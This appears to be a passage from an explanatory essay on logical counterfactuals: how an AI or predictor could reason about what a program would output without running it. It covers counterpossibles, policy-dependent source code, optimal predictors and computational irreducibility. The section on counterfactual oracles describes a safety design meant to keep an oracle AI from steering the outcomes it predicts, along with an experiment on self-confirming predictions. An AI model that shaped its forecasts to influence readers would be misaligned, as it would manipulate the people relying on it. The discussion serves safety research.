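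These exceptions matter more for the proposals about an AI's goal than for pumps. Christiano's process of reflection starts from a model of a particular person's brain, so if that person is alive, something very much like part of the unrun computation already exists. Suppose the process concluded that solitude is the best thing in life. If that conclusion came from the person's character, she would probably say something similar in conversation, and a predictor that left all its expectations about her unchanged would ignore a real connection. The overlap is even larger for Leake's expression, which includes simulations of universes that may match our own history up to the moment of the question. Such connections are central to infra-Bayesian physicalism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of agents, which treats a program as running when the state of the world depends on its output.

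Like the contractor, the AI acts on a guess about its goal. If its guesses are good, supposing a different goal means supposing that it would have guessed differently and done something else. To find out how its actual plan would score under the different goal, it has to suppose that goal while holding its own guess fixed.

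## Is there a fact about what would follow from an impossible output?

"If D printed 2, its output would be even" sounds true, and "if D printed 2, pumps would be free" sounds false. Both sentences are counterpossibles, because D can only print 1, and philosophers disagree about whether a counterpossible can be false. If none can, then any answer a predictor gives about what would follow from D printing 2 is correct.

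### Why every answer might be true

The standard account of counterfactuals, from Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A were so, C would be so" is true if C holds in the worlds most similar to ours where A holds. D prints 1 in every possible world, so there are no worlds where it prints 2. Any conditional that begins "if D printed 2" therefore counts as true, because it has no counterexample. In modern logic, "every unicorn is gentle" counts as true for the same reason, since there are no unicorns.

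The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends this result. He argues that it follows from assumptions that are hard to give up:

1. The truth of the conditional depends only on which worlds make A true and which of those also make C true. What happens in worlds without A is irrelevant.
2. If A is impossible, there are no worlds of either kind, whatever C is. So all conditionals that begin with A are true together or false together.
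3. "If A were so, A would be so" is always true.
4. So every conditional that begins with an impossible A is true.

"If D printed 2, D would print 2" is surely true, so "if D printed 2, pumps would be free" must be true too. Opponents usually reject the first step.

Trivially true conditionals can still be informative. Suppose an engineer who has run D tells the town, "If D printed 2, then 2 + 2 would be 5." Anyone who trusts her can infer that D doesn't print 2. Williamson makes this point with the example of a hearer who wonders whether Plato was Socrates. But the town wouldn't learn from her statement how two pumps would affect its budget.

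The account also gives odd results for a predictor that doesn't know D's output. Take "if D printed 2, the town would run short". If D doesn't print 2, which has a probability of 0.7, the conditional is trivially true. If D does print 2, the "if" part holds in our own world, so the conditional is true exactly when the town runs short. The predictor's credence that D prints 2 and the town runs short was 0.18, so its credence in the conditional should be 0.7 + 0.18 = 0.88. By the same reasoning, its credence in "if D printed 2, the town would *not* run short" should be 0.7 + 0.12 = 0.82, even though the town can't plan with both conditionals.

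The useful figure was the conditional credence, 0.6, which is not the credence in either statement. This kind of mismatch also arises with possible outputs. Williamson cites results, beginning with Lewis's, showing that under very general conditions no conditional statement can be relied on to have a probability equal to the matching conditional probability. The 0.6 can therefore summarize well what the predictor knows about pumps and budgets, even if it doesn't measure confidence in any fact about what would follow from an output of 2.

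### Why some of them seem false

The best-known objection to the standard account is an example based on the work of the philosopher Daniel Nolan. Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. It seems plainly false that sick children in the South American mountains would have cared if he had secretly succeeded.

Williamson thinks the conditional is true, and he explains why it seems false. To judge a conditional, people suppose the "if" part, ask whether the "then" part seems right, and judge the whole conditional the same way. So once they accept a conditional, they reject the one with the opposite ending. This works well when the "if" part is possible, but when it is impossible, both endings may follow from it, and people accept whichever they reach first and reject the other.

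One of Williamson's examples is "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3". It sounds false, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were one too, their difference, 1, would also be divisible by 3. Every whole number would then be divisible by 3, including 290. This argument is as good as the first but takes longer to find. On Williamson's view, if a weak predictor works out a sensible price for two pumps before it reaches a contradiction, that price is just the consequence it happened to derive first, not a discovery about a world where D prints 2.

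Proofs by contradiction are Williamson's best evidence. Let p! be the product of all whole numbers from 1 to p. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than the largest prime. Mathematicians accept both conditionals and conclude that there is no largest prime. A theory that let them accept only one would invalidate the proof.

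This shows that opposite counterpossibles can both be true, but it doesn't show that all counterpossibles are true. Perhaps people hold all of arithmetic fixed in a proof and give up some of it in other conversations. Williamson answers that the argument about primes still sounds compelling even when the supposition obviously conflicts with arithmetic. He is right about primes, where the aim is to refute the supposition, but someone who asks how the town would pay for two pumps isn't trying to refute anything.

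Williamson's psychological explanation also has exceptions. In *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, Dohrn repeats an example from Berto, French, Priest and Ripley (2018). "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both seem true. If people always rejected the opposite of what they had accepted, one of the two should seem false. Williamson himself uses similar cases as evidence that the habit is fallible.

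### Worlds where D prints 2

Nolan (1997) and Berto and his colleagues want some counterpossibles to be false, so they add impossible worlds to the possible ones. One common version treats an impossible world as a set of sentences that need not be consistent or include everything that follows from its members. Such a world can contain "D prints 2" and "pumps cost the usual amount" without containing "pumps are free". If worlds like this are closer to ours than any world where D prints 2 and pumps are free, then "if D printed 2, pumps would be free" is false, as it seemed to be.

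The answer depends on what makes one impossible world closer than another. Nolan was tempted by the condition that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. Under this condition, ordinary counterfactuals, such as whether a match would have lit if struck, can be judged without considering impossible worlds. But every world where D prints 2 is impossible, and the condition doesn't rank impossible worlds against each other.

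Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno (2013) proposed a way to compare the closeness of impossible worlds. The closer world is the one with fewer sentences that conflict with the background facts held fixed in the conversation. If two worlds tie, the closer one is the one that preserves more of the relevant implications that the speaker can recognise without observation. Williamson objects that these worlds may contain infinitely many sentences, so counting may not show which is closer.

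The measure has trouble with D even when the counts are finite. Suppose the background facts include "D's output is odd". One world contains "D prints 2" and "D's output is even", which makes two conflicts. Another contains "D prints 2" and "D's output is odd", which makes one. The measure ranks the second world as closer, which implies that if D printed 2, its output would be odd.

The obvious remedy is to stop holding fixed the fact that the output is odd, but then somebody also has to decide whether to hold fixed the rainfall total, the last step of the program and the contractor's order. The same decision came up over which links to cut in a graph of D's consequences. Brogaard and Salerno's measure starts from a list of fixed facts, so it can't be used to choose them. Once somebody has chosen the facts, the predictor can say what would follow, but someone else could choose differently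 without making a mistake.

A further difficulty is that ordinary counterfactuals don't seem to depend on what we call things. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus, so whatever would happen if Hesperus exploded would also happen if Phosphorus did. If a second copy of D's code turns up in a file labelled E, a predictor that hasn't compared the files might suppose that D prints 2 and E prints 1. If names make no difference, it is supposing that a single program prints both numbers. Supporters of impossible worlds can reply that names matter here, but Williamson finds it implausible that counterfactuals depend on names only when the supposition is impossible.

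The dependence on names is less surprising if these conditionals are about somebody's knowledge. *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* argues that we read counterpossibles this way whenever they are not trivial. A predictor's credences certainly depend on names, since it may not know that the two files match. This reading suits the predictor, but the answer then changes with the reasoner. The ignorant predictor's 0.6 is correct given its information, while the same question has no answer for an engineer who has run D.

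### If an undecidable problem were decidable

Matthias Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that mathematicians need counterpossibles that are really true and others that are really false. His examples come from computability theory. A problem is decidable if some algorithm correctly answers each of its yes-or-no questions in a finite time. Three famous problems are undecidable:

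- The halting problem asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input.
- The validity problem asks whether a given sentence of standard logic is true because of its form alone.
- Arithmetical truth asks whether a given statement about whole numbers is true.

Jenny holds that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too, but arithmetical truth would still be undecidable. Algorithms are abstract objects, so if there is no algorithm for the validity problem, there could not have been one. Both conditionals are therefore counterpossibles, and on the standard account it would be equally true that if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be too.

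Jenny's verdicts rely on a method for turning questions about halting into questions about validity. An oracle is an imagined device that correctly answers any question about one chosen problem. A program with an oracle for validity can answer every question about halting, but it can't answer every question about arithmetic. Theorists therefore say that the halting problem is reducible to the validity problem and that arithmetical truth is not.

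Textbooks introduce reducibility with conditionals. In a 1958 book, Martin Davis asks what else we could solve if we could solve a given problem. If every such conditional that supposes a solution to an undecidable problem were true, every problem would be reducible to every undecidable one, and the theory would have nothing left to study. Jenny thinks philosophers should revise their account of conditionals before concluding that an established branch of mathematics has no subject matter.

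Jenny also answers the question about closeness. Mathematicians already rank undecidable problems by which other problems an oracle for each one would solve. Each of Jenny's worlds is a collection of problems that count as decidable there, and it has to include everything reducible to its members. The closest world where the validity problem is decidable adds only that problem and whatever reduces to it, which includes the halting problem but not arithmetical truth. No outright contradiction holds in any of these worlds, so conditionals that begin with one remain trivially true.

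One reply is that theorists can say all this without counterpossibles, by saying that there is an algorithm that would decide the halting problem if it were given complete information about the validity problem. Nothing in that statement is impossible. Jenny agrees that it describes the right relation, but points out that people have to learn what an algorithm of this kind is, and that a standard textbook by Hartley Rogers uses the counterpossible to teach it.

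Dohrn answers that the teaching works even if all the conditionals are strictly true. Readers will sort the problems correctly as long as they argue from the "if" part to the "then" part without asking whether the "if" part is possible. He also cites a complaint by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne (2020) that none of Jenny's examples of *denied* mathematical counterfactuals come from mathematicians' own writing. Dohrn's reply looks sufficient, because the theorems are about methods of conversion, and whether these exist doesn't depend on what philosophers decide about counterpossibles.

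Even if Jenny is right, his argument doesn't extend to D. In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016), a summary for logicians, he explains that his conditionals suppose that the Church–Turing thesis is false, not that any theorem is. The thesis is that algorithms can decide only what Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can decide. An oracle always gives correct answers, and "D prints 2" is an incorrect one. Arithmetic is the same in all of Jenny's worlds, so D prints 1 in all of them.

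His ranking also wouldn't help if somebody added worlds where D has a different output. It ranks problems by how hard they are to decide, and one wrong entry in an infinite list of answers doesn't change the difficulty, since a program can store the exception. The restatement with an oracle is more useful as a model. It leaves the answers to one problem unspecified and describes what an algorithm could do with them. The engineer did something similar when she wrote n for D's output, and her formula's result for n = 2 is an ordinary mathematical fact.

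### Supposing a different program

Jessica Taylor, a researcher in agent foundations, has proposed two ways to do without logical counterfactuals. She considers a robot that learns its own source code, A, and then takes action X although it felt free to take Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X in that situation. To say that it could still have taken Y, the robot seems to need a world where A outputs Y, but no such world is consistent.

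Her first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. The robot could reason about either action while it was uncertain, but once it has acted, the only fact is what it did. Applied to D, this means the town was right to consider all three outputs while it didn't know which one D would give, and that no question about the 2 remains for an engineer who has seen the 1.

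Taylor states the view with the plain "if" of logic, so "if D prints 2, the town runs short" means only that either D doesn't print 2 or the town runs short. The predictor's credence in that is again the unhelpful 0.88. A critic suggested that conditional credences, which give 0.6, would fit the view better. Taylor worried that reasoners with different knowledge will disagree about the conditionals, which makes it hard for one to evaluate another's choice. For example, the engineer already knows that D prints 1, so she can't use her own conditionals to judge whether the embankment was a sensible choice and has to go back to what the town knew.

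Taylor came to prefer the second alternative, policy-dependent source code. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every series of observations. The same code can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, say B. It would have seen B when it looked at its code, and its programmers would have written B. This involves no contradiction, but it does require supposing a different past.

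The critic doubted that such worlds would be a good guide to action. Suppose a robot has learned over a lifetime that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To consider going right, it has to imagine a version of itself whose code goes right despite that experience. The most likely worlds containing such a robot may be very different from ours. In some of them going right may pay $100, so the robot might go right in ours because of them. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine that a program which always picks the best-paying action picks the worse one. She accepted that the theory was not yet worked out, but thought it was more promising than one whose worlds are inconsistent.

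One can reduce the problem by supposing the smallest change, so that B is exactly like A except in this one situation. Taylor regarded this as one version of her idea. This supposition is reasonable for a robot, because its body, history and set of choices stay the same while we imagine different code inside it.

Only its code identifies D, so if the code were different, we would be asking about another program, D′. The question can still be about D only if "D" stands for a role, such as "whatever program the town's engineers wrote". Then "if D printed 2" means "if the engineers had written a program that prints 2", and what follows depends on why they would have written it.

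The engineers might have written D′ because the rainfall records were different. Its output would then be evidence about the storms, and the chance that the town can't pay for two pumps would be 0.6. Or they might have mistyped the last line, in which case the 2 is not evidence about the weather or the town's money, and the chance stays at 0.49. If the two explanations are equally likely, the chance is 0.545. All of these answers to the town's question about its pumps are consistent, but they depend on guesses about the engineers.

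The role is harder to find for Christiano's process of reflection, because the process is a purely mathematical object. If the AI supposes that the definition was different, it is imagining having been given another goal. But it needs to know what its actual goal might turn out to be, and Taylor's substitution removes that question.

### Simulating the altered program

Someone might accept D′ and simulate it, along with as much of the town as seems relevant. Gan (2025), in *Can simulations aid counterfactual reasoning?*, argues that simulations and counterfactuals follow different logics. "If a vehicle had decelerated, snow would have been white" is true on the usual understanding, because slowing a vehicle does not change the colour of snow. But the matching claim about a simulation, that any simulation of a vehicle slowing down would have white snow in it, seems false, because a traffic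 simulation need not contain any snow.

According to Gan, an artificial system that relies on simulation can reason reliably about counterfactuals only so far as it has adequate notions of which worlds are similar, which propositions are relevant to one another, and which stipulations are compatible. Compatibility is already a problem in D's case, because "the program is D" and "the program prints 2" are incompatible. Whoever sets up the simulation therefore has to alter the code, and the simulated town will have whatever budget and weather they gave it.

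The difference remains even when the supposition is true. If D does print 1, whether the town would run short given that output depends on the money it actually has. A simulation with a stipulated output of 1 will give the right answer only if it also includes a copy of the town's accounts.

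## What keeps the answers accurate if no run ever checks them?

The predictor has given the town a credence of 0.3 that D prints 2 and, supposing it does, a credence of 0.6 that the town will run short of money. Running D would test the first credence only weakly, because one program gives only one result. No run could test the second, because D prints 1, and running it would only show that the supposition was false. The town could still find out whether it had enough money for two pumps, but only under rainfall that leads D to print 1.

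### Running a few programs at random

One way to keep credences about outputs accurate is to run some of the programs and reward the predictor for doing well. The reward should be highest, on average, when the predictor reports the credence it really has. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule, and a common one is minus the squared error. Let F be 1 if D prints 2 and 0 if it doesn't. A predictor that reports o then scores

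S(F, o) = −(F − o)².

With a credence of 0.3, it can expect −0.21 if it reports 0.3, −0.25 if it reports 0.5 and −0.3 if it reports 0.

Nobody can work out this score without knowing F, and the engineers wanted to avoid running D. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a system that needs the true value only occasionally. They call it a counterfactual oracle, an oracle being an AI that does nothing except answer questions. It works like this:

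1. Somebody asks for the value of F, and the oracle writes down an answer, o.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. Call the event that it does E.
3. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and gives the oracle the score S(F, o).
4. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.

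The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 otherwise. To maximise it, the oracle should report E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Only hidden answers earn anything, but the oracle has to write each answer before it knows whether the device will hide it, so it can't save its effort for those.

The method requires people to find the true answer whenever the device hides the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer is hidden. With programs like D, the engineers would run the program only after hiding the answer, so most of the time the oracle is predicting a run that never takes place.

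Suppose the engineers have 1,000 such programs and the device hides each answer with a probability of 1%. They will run about 10 programs and skip the other 990. If the oracle is wrong about 2 of the 10, its observed error rate is 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. An exact 95% confidence interval goes from about 3% to 56%. The engineers can conclude little more than that the oracle probably does better than picking one of three outputs at random, which would be wrong 67% of the time. To reduce the standard error to one percentage point, they would need 1,600 runs, which would take 160,000 programs at a 1% hiding rate.

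Since the device chose the 10 programs at random, the engineers can apply this rough estimate to the 990 they didn't run. But the estimate is an average, so they can't use it to determine whether the oracle was right about D.

### Why hide the answer?

For D, the random runs alone keep the answers accurate. Hiding the answer makes no difference, because D's output is the same whether or not anyone reads the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke hide it because many predictions affect what they predict. A forecast that the town will run short of money, for example, may make the town spend less. They wanted an oracle with nothing to gain from influencing its readers.

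An experiment illustrated the effect by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If people did see it, the company made 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company with a fixed profit of 6 and a public prediction of 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. It still made errors on public predictions, because it was predicting what the companies would have made if nobody had seen them.

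Christiano asked whether the design needs a reward at all. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replied that a plain sequence predictor is enough, meaning a system that only forecasts the next entry in a record of observations. Whenever the device hides a forecast, the record gets a special marker, e. The predictor always forecasts the next entry as if e had just appeared, whether or not it has. For this to work, a hidden forecast must have no effect on what it forecasts. If h is the record so far, then for any two forecasts y and y′,

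P(next entry | h, e, y) = P(next entry | h, e, y′).

For programs like D, the marker would also mean that the engineers had run the program. Without the marker, the most accurate forecast of the next entry would be a blank, because nobody would have run anything.

Both versions fail if people ask again after the device hides an answer. If they always repeat the question until they get an answer they can read, the hidden answer is scored against a profit made after investors read a prediction. For the company that makes 6 when nobody reads a prediction, an oracle trained on such profits will settle on roughly the prediction that comes true when investors read it, x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, which is 10.5 instead of 6. One could score the oracle only when the device also hides every repeat, but if each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, three in a row are hidden only once in a million times.

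Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is a rule against asking the same question again. Rubi and Johannes, who studied oracles in a research mentoring programme, think people who want an answer will probably break it, perhaps by rephrasing the question. They also say two companies could cause the same problem without either asking twice. If each has its own oracle and both ask about semiconductor prices, each oracle will assume that its own answer is hidden but people will read the other's.

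### What the checked cases leave open

Even a perfect record on the checked cases doesn't show what an oracle has learned to predict. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data that its own predictions had not affected. It could learn to predict what will happen, or what would happen if it made no prediction. Both kinds of prediction fit the data equally well and differ only once people start acting on them.

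Training on randomly hidden answers narrows the choice of counterfactual, because it rewards predictions about a world where nobody reads the answer. But this may not be the counterfactual people want, because other oracles can still affect that world. Rubi and Johannes think it would be safer to predict a world where nobody can build oracles, but they don't know how to train for that, since no training case could come from such a world. They add that training may favour a picture of the counterfactual world that is easy to predict over one that is accurate, because nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes from outside.

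Programs like D have a version of this problem too. Suppose that every checked program finishes within a week, and that the engineers would stop any longer run and record "no answer". The oracle might learn to predict what each program prints, or what the engineers would record. For a program that needs a thousand years, the first rule gives an output and the second gives "no answer", which the engineers would notice. They probably wouldn't notice if the rules differed because the checking machine mishandles very large rainfall totals, since either rule would then give a believable number of pumps.

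### Programs that nobody can ever run

Random checks can't help with Christiano's process of reflection, because no physical computer could run it. The probability of E is zero, so the reward I_E × S(F, o) is zero for every answer, and calculating the expected value of F given E would mean dividing by zero. The oracle's operators could tell it that a check might happen, but a capable oracle could work out that it won't.

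Checking an answer about a dangerous program means running it, which risks the harm people were trying to avoid. Suppose 1,000 programs would each cause a disaster if run. If engineers run each one with a probability of 1%, they should expect about 10 disasters, and their chance of having none is about one in 23,000. If they lower the probability to one in a million, they will probably avoid disaster but almost certainly never check an answer.

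The engineers can instead test the predictor on related programs that are small or harmless enough to run. They could check its predictions for programs that take a thousand steps, then a million, and see whether the error rate rises. If the predictor fails on the small programs, there is little reason to trust it on the large ones. But the small programs aren't a random sample of all programs, so the standard error no longer measures how far off the engineers' estimate of the error rate might be for the large ones.

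Some mathematical patterns hold in every case anyone can compute but fail in others. The logarithmic integral, a standard formula for estimating the number of primes below a given limit, has been slightly too high at every limit where anyone has counted the primes. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low, and the first known region where this happens is near 10^316. A predictor trained on all the counts ever made would wrongly predict, with high confidence, that the formula is too high there as well.

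*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) proves that learning from solved examples works under certain conditions. The method needs a fast way to generate questions together with estimates of the answers that are right on average. With a budget of K steps, it generates about (log K)² solved examples and tests every program up to about log K bits long on them, running each for K steps. It then uses the program with the smallest squared error on the new question. In the limit, no other fast method does better on average.

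Creating a solved example can be much easier than answering a given question. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows whether the smaller one ends in 3, but someone given only the product may have to factor it to find out. Similarly, the engineers could choose a number of pumps first and then invent rainfall records to match. But the theorem requires the solved examples to follow approximately the same probability distribution as the questions, and invented rainfall records may not closely resemble real ones. For Christiano's process, nobody knows how to produce even one example of what a person would conclude after a million years of thought.

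A predictor can also check its estimates against one another without any solved examples. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* discusses a principle of unpredictable errors for methods that estimate mathematical quantities from a set of arguments. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y from the arguments Π, one way to state the principle is

G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0.

With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the predictor's estimate of D's output is 1.7. If it also estimated, from the same arguments, that 1.7 was too low by 0.2, it should have given 1.9 instead. The update describes important drawbacks of this formula, which come from putting one estimate inside another. A more basic limitation is that a predictor can satisfy the formula and still be badly wrong about D if nothing in its arguments reveals the error.

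### What would an approximately right answer be?

Vanessa Kosoy raised another difficulty in an exchange with Christiano about predicting the result of very long human deliberation. An exact prediction may be computationally infeasible, and it is hard to define what counts as a valid approximation without first specifying the goal in some other way.

For D, it is easy to judge how much an error matters, because a prediction of 2 is wrong by one pump and the town knows what a pump costs. But suppose the deliberation produces a rule for scoring actions. A predicted rule could match the true one on 99.9% of actions and still be disastrous, because an AI that looks for the highest score may pick one of the few actions that the predicted rule overrates. Judging which errors matter requires knowing how good or bad the actions are, which is what the deliberation was supposed to determine.

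Christiano replied that his AI would choose actions that do well given its uncertainty about U, without trying to predict the result. He thought this captured the right notion of an approximate prediction. It avoids the need to define how close one rule is to another, but it works only if the AI's credences about U are good. Without a run or a supply of solved examples, it is hard to see what would make them good. Kosoy still thought the approach was worth exploring.

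### When good predictors have to agree

Nothing so far checks the 0.6 credence that the town will run short if D prints 2. Kosoy's work does give a reason to think such a number isn't arbitrary, since all sufficiently good predictors would give nearly the same one.

Kosoy and Appel use a bet to explain what they mean by a good predictor. A friend sees the number 7614829 on a car's licence plate and bets you at 10 to 1 that it isn't prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you can see that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Combined with how common primes of that size are, this gives a probability of about 22% that it is prime, so you should take the bet. The number is 271 × 28099, so you would lose, but 22% was a sensible estimate for someone with so little time.

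*Optimal predictor schemes* makes this idea precise for predictors whose computing budget can grow. For each size k, there is a collection of programs and a probability distribution μₖ for picking one. A predictor is optimal if no other polynomial-time predictor has a smaller average squared error, except by an amount that goes to zero as the budget grows.

Now let m(x) be 1 if program x prints 2 and 0 otherwise. Let r be an optimal predictor of m, so that r(x) is its credence that x prints 2. Let p and q be two predictors of whether a town will run short, both optimal on the programs that really do print 2. The result is that if r(x) is always at least some positive number c, then

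E[(p(x) − q(x))²] → 0,

where the average is over all the programs and not just those that print 2. The two predictors therefore nearly always agree about what follows from an output of 2, even for programs that print something else.

The argument has three steps, in which ≈ means that the difference vanishes in the limit:

1. E[m(x)(p(x) − q(x))²] ≈ 0. This says that p and q agree on the programs that print 2. If they didn't, their average, (p + q)/2, would have a smaller squared error than at least one of them, which would then not be optimal.
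2. E[r(x)(p(x) − q(x))²] ≈ 0. A fast program can compute (p − q)². If the errors in r were correlated with this quantity, one could use it to improve r, but r is already optimal. So replacing m with r makes almost no difference to the average.
3. E[(p(x) − q(x))²] ≤ E[r(x)(p(x) − q(x))²] / c ≈ 0. This follows because r(x) is never less than c.

A smaller c gives a weaker bound. Suppose the average in step 2 is 0.0002. If c is 0.1, the mean squared difference between p and q is at most 0.002, so they typically differ by no more than about 0.045. If c is 0.001, the bound is 0.2, which is nearly useless because it allows a typical difference of about 0.45. Under the theorem, c can shrink as the programs get larger, but only slowly enough that dividing by it doesn't undo the first two steps.

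Without the lower bound, the predictors could disagree freely. If a quick look at the last loop shows that a program prints an odd number, p could give a 0% chance of a shortage on the supposition that it prints 2, and q could give 100%. Neither would lose any accuracy, because the last loop of a program that does print 2 never shows this. The lower bound requires that no fast method can rule out an output of 2 for any program in the collection. A predictor then can't easily do well on the programs that print 2 while giving strange answers about the others, because it can't tell the two groups apart.

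Kosoy and Appel say their estimators make sense of "what if" questions that would be meaningless in classical mathematics because of the principle of explosion. This is an advance on the market in mathematical statements, whose rules eventually allow any answer about an output that deduction has refuted. But the answers are still conditional credences. Kosoy and Appel also prove that applying the usual formula for conditional credence to optimal predictors gives another optimal predictor, if the programs that print 2 aren't too rare. The answer for D is therefore still a figure like 0.6. It reflects how often towns run short when a program that looks like D does print 2, so the output counts as evidence about the rain.

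### Can D meet the condition?

D can't meet the condition by itself. Optimality is a property of averages in the limit, so a predictor could give any answer about one particular program and still be optimal. If D were the only program in question, the best fast predictor would have the answer already written into it. Its credence that D prints 2 would be 0, and there would be no lower bound.

An endless list with one program for each size, such as the list of towns that suited a logical inductor, with one program Dₙ for each n, doesn't help here. Kosoy and Appel allow many of their predictors a short hint for each size, and if there is only one program of that size, the hint can be its output. An optimal predictor with such hints has to be almost perfect, so its credence in an output of 2 will be close to 0 for programs that print something else. If hints aren't allowed, an optimal predictor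 exists only where a nearly perfect one does.

The engineers would need a large collection of programs of each size, such as one for every possible set of rainfall records. They would also need to know that predicting an output of 2 is hard for all of these programs, but they could at best assume it. Prediction would have to be even harder in the version where Kosoy proves that optimal predictors always exist, because the definition lets a predictor become practically certain of anything it could compute in slightly more than polynomial time. The proof also relies on hints, which Kosoy and Appel acknowledge might take a great deal of computation to work out in advance, or might even be impossible to compute.

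If D is a random member of a suitable collection, the result does constrain good predictors' answers about it. With a mean squared difference of 0.002, at most 5% of the programs can have two answers that differ by more than 0.2, so D probably isn't one of them. But D belongs to many collections, such as programs about rainfall, programs about coastal towns and programs with a billion steps, and the share of towns that run short after an output of 2 may differ between them. Good predictors will agree once the collection is chosen, but the theorem gives no rule for choosing it.

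Nobody could test a predictor of Christiano's process on the versions that start from other people's brains, because nobody could run those versions either.

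## Can an output be predicted without carrying out the computation?

Anyone who knows that D prints 1, 2 or 3 can list its possible outputs without reading its code. The town's table of scores didn't require code either, because each score depends only on the scheme and the number of pumps. But the credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 must come from knowledge about D in particular, and the most reliable source of that knowledge is D's own steps.

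The difference is larger for longer outputs. In QACI, the person's answer might be a gigabyte of data, which is 8 billion bits. Given enough time, a program of a few lines could print every possible block of that length, including the right answer. But a predictor with no other information could only give each block a credence of one in 2^8,000,000,000. The list is useless without better weights, and working them out may involve carrying out the computation.

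### What the limits rule out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single method can tell for every program and input whether the program will stop. It is still easy to tell for many programs. For example, a program that only prints a number will stop, and one that only jumps back to its first line will run forever. Turing's result doesn't prevent anyone from predicting D's output, because the engineers already know that D stops.

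The limits that matter for D are about time. Suppose a predictor predicts the output of any program and always finishes before the program would. We can write a program C that runs this predictor on C's own code and then prints a different number from the one predicted. The predictor finishes before C, but its prediction is wrong. So no predictor can be both right about every program and faster than every program.

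In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used an argument of this type to prove the time hierarchy theorem. Let n be the length of a question. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), then there is a yes-or-no problem that some program solves in about g(n) steps and no program solves in about f(n) steps. For example, there is a problem that can be solved in about n³ steps, but no method always solves it in n².

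The theorem is about problems with infinitely many questions, and it implies only that a fast method fails on some of them. It doesn't apply to D alone, since a program that just prints 1 gives the right answer immediately. But the engineers don't know which one-line program to trust. The theorem also doesn't rule out a method that takes n² steps and answers 99% of the questions correctly.

But credences don't help against a program like C. Suppose C runs the predictor to get its credences in 1, 2 and 3, then prints the number with the lowest credence. The lowest of three credences can't be more than a third, so the predictor never gives the true output a higher credence than that. The town's engineers had no reason to make D work this way. Christiano's process of reflection could, because the people in it have an unlimited computer and could run the AI to see what it predicts they will do,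 but they would have to want to make the prediction wrong.

### Processes with no quick answer

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that for many ordinary-looking processes, no method finds the outcome substantially faster than carrying out the process, even though nobody designed them to defeat a predictor. He calls this computational irreducibility. His evidence came largely from experiments with cellular automata. In the simplest ones, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and all the cells change together according to a fixed rule, which sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Most of these rules soon produce simple or repetitive patterns that are easy to predict. Wolfram conjectures that some of the others are irreducible.

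Rule 110 is the best-studied case. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. Computing one cell's value after t steps in the obvious way takes t² updates, or a million for t = 1,000.

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. But his construction could slow a computation down exponentially, so it didn't rule out a quick way to predict Rule 110. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods (2006) removed the exponential slowdown and proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. So if many processors running in parallel could predict t steps of Rule 110 in a time that grew only like a power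 of log t, every problem in P would have a similarly fast parallel method. Most theorists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

Even if they are right, Rule 110 might have useful shortcuts. P-completeness doesn't exclude a method that takes t^1.5 updates instead of t², which would be a thousand times faster for t = 1,000,000. The proof also relies on specially prepared starting rows that encode hard computations, and it is about exact answers, so it doesn't show how well a quick method could guess a cell on an ordinary row.

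In quantum physics, "counterfactual computation" means learning a computation's output without running it. Graeme Mitchison and Richard Jozsa (2001) consider a quantum computer loaded with a program and ready to run. An experimenter puts it into a superposition of running and not running, then lets the two histories interfere. Some measurement results reveal the output even though, in the sense that Mitchison and Jozsa define, the computer did not run. They proved that for a yes-or-no question, the chances of learning a "yes" and of learning a "no" this way can't add up to more than 1. Onur Hosten and colleagues (2006) demonstrated the effect with light and claimed a way to exceed that limit, but Mitchison and Jozsa disputed the claim. The effect requires building a machine that could run the program, so it is no use for Christiano's process. For D, it would at best reveal the 1, and the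 town would still not know what would follow from a 2.

### Skipping steps and dropping details

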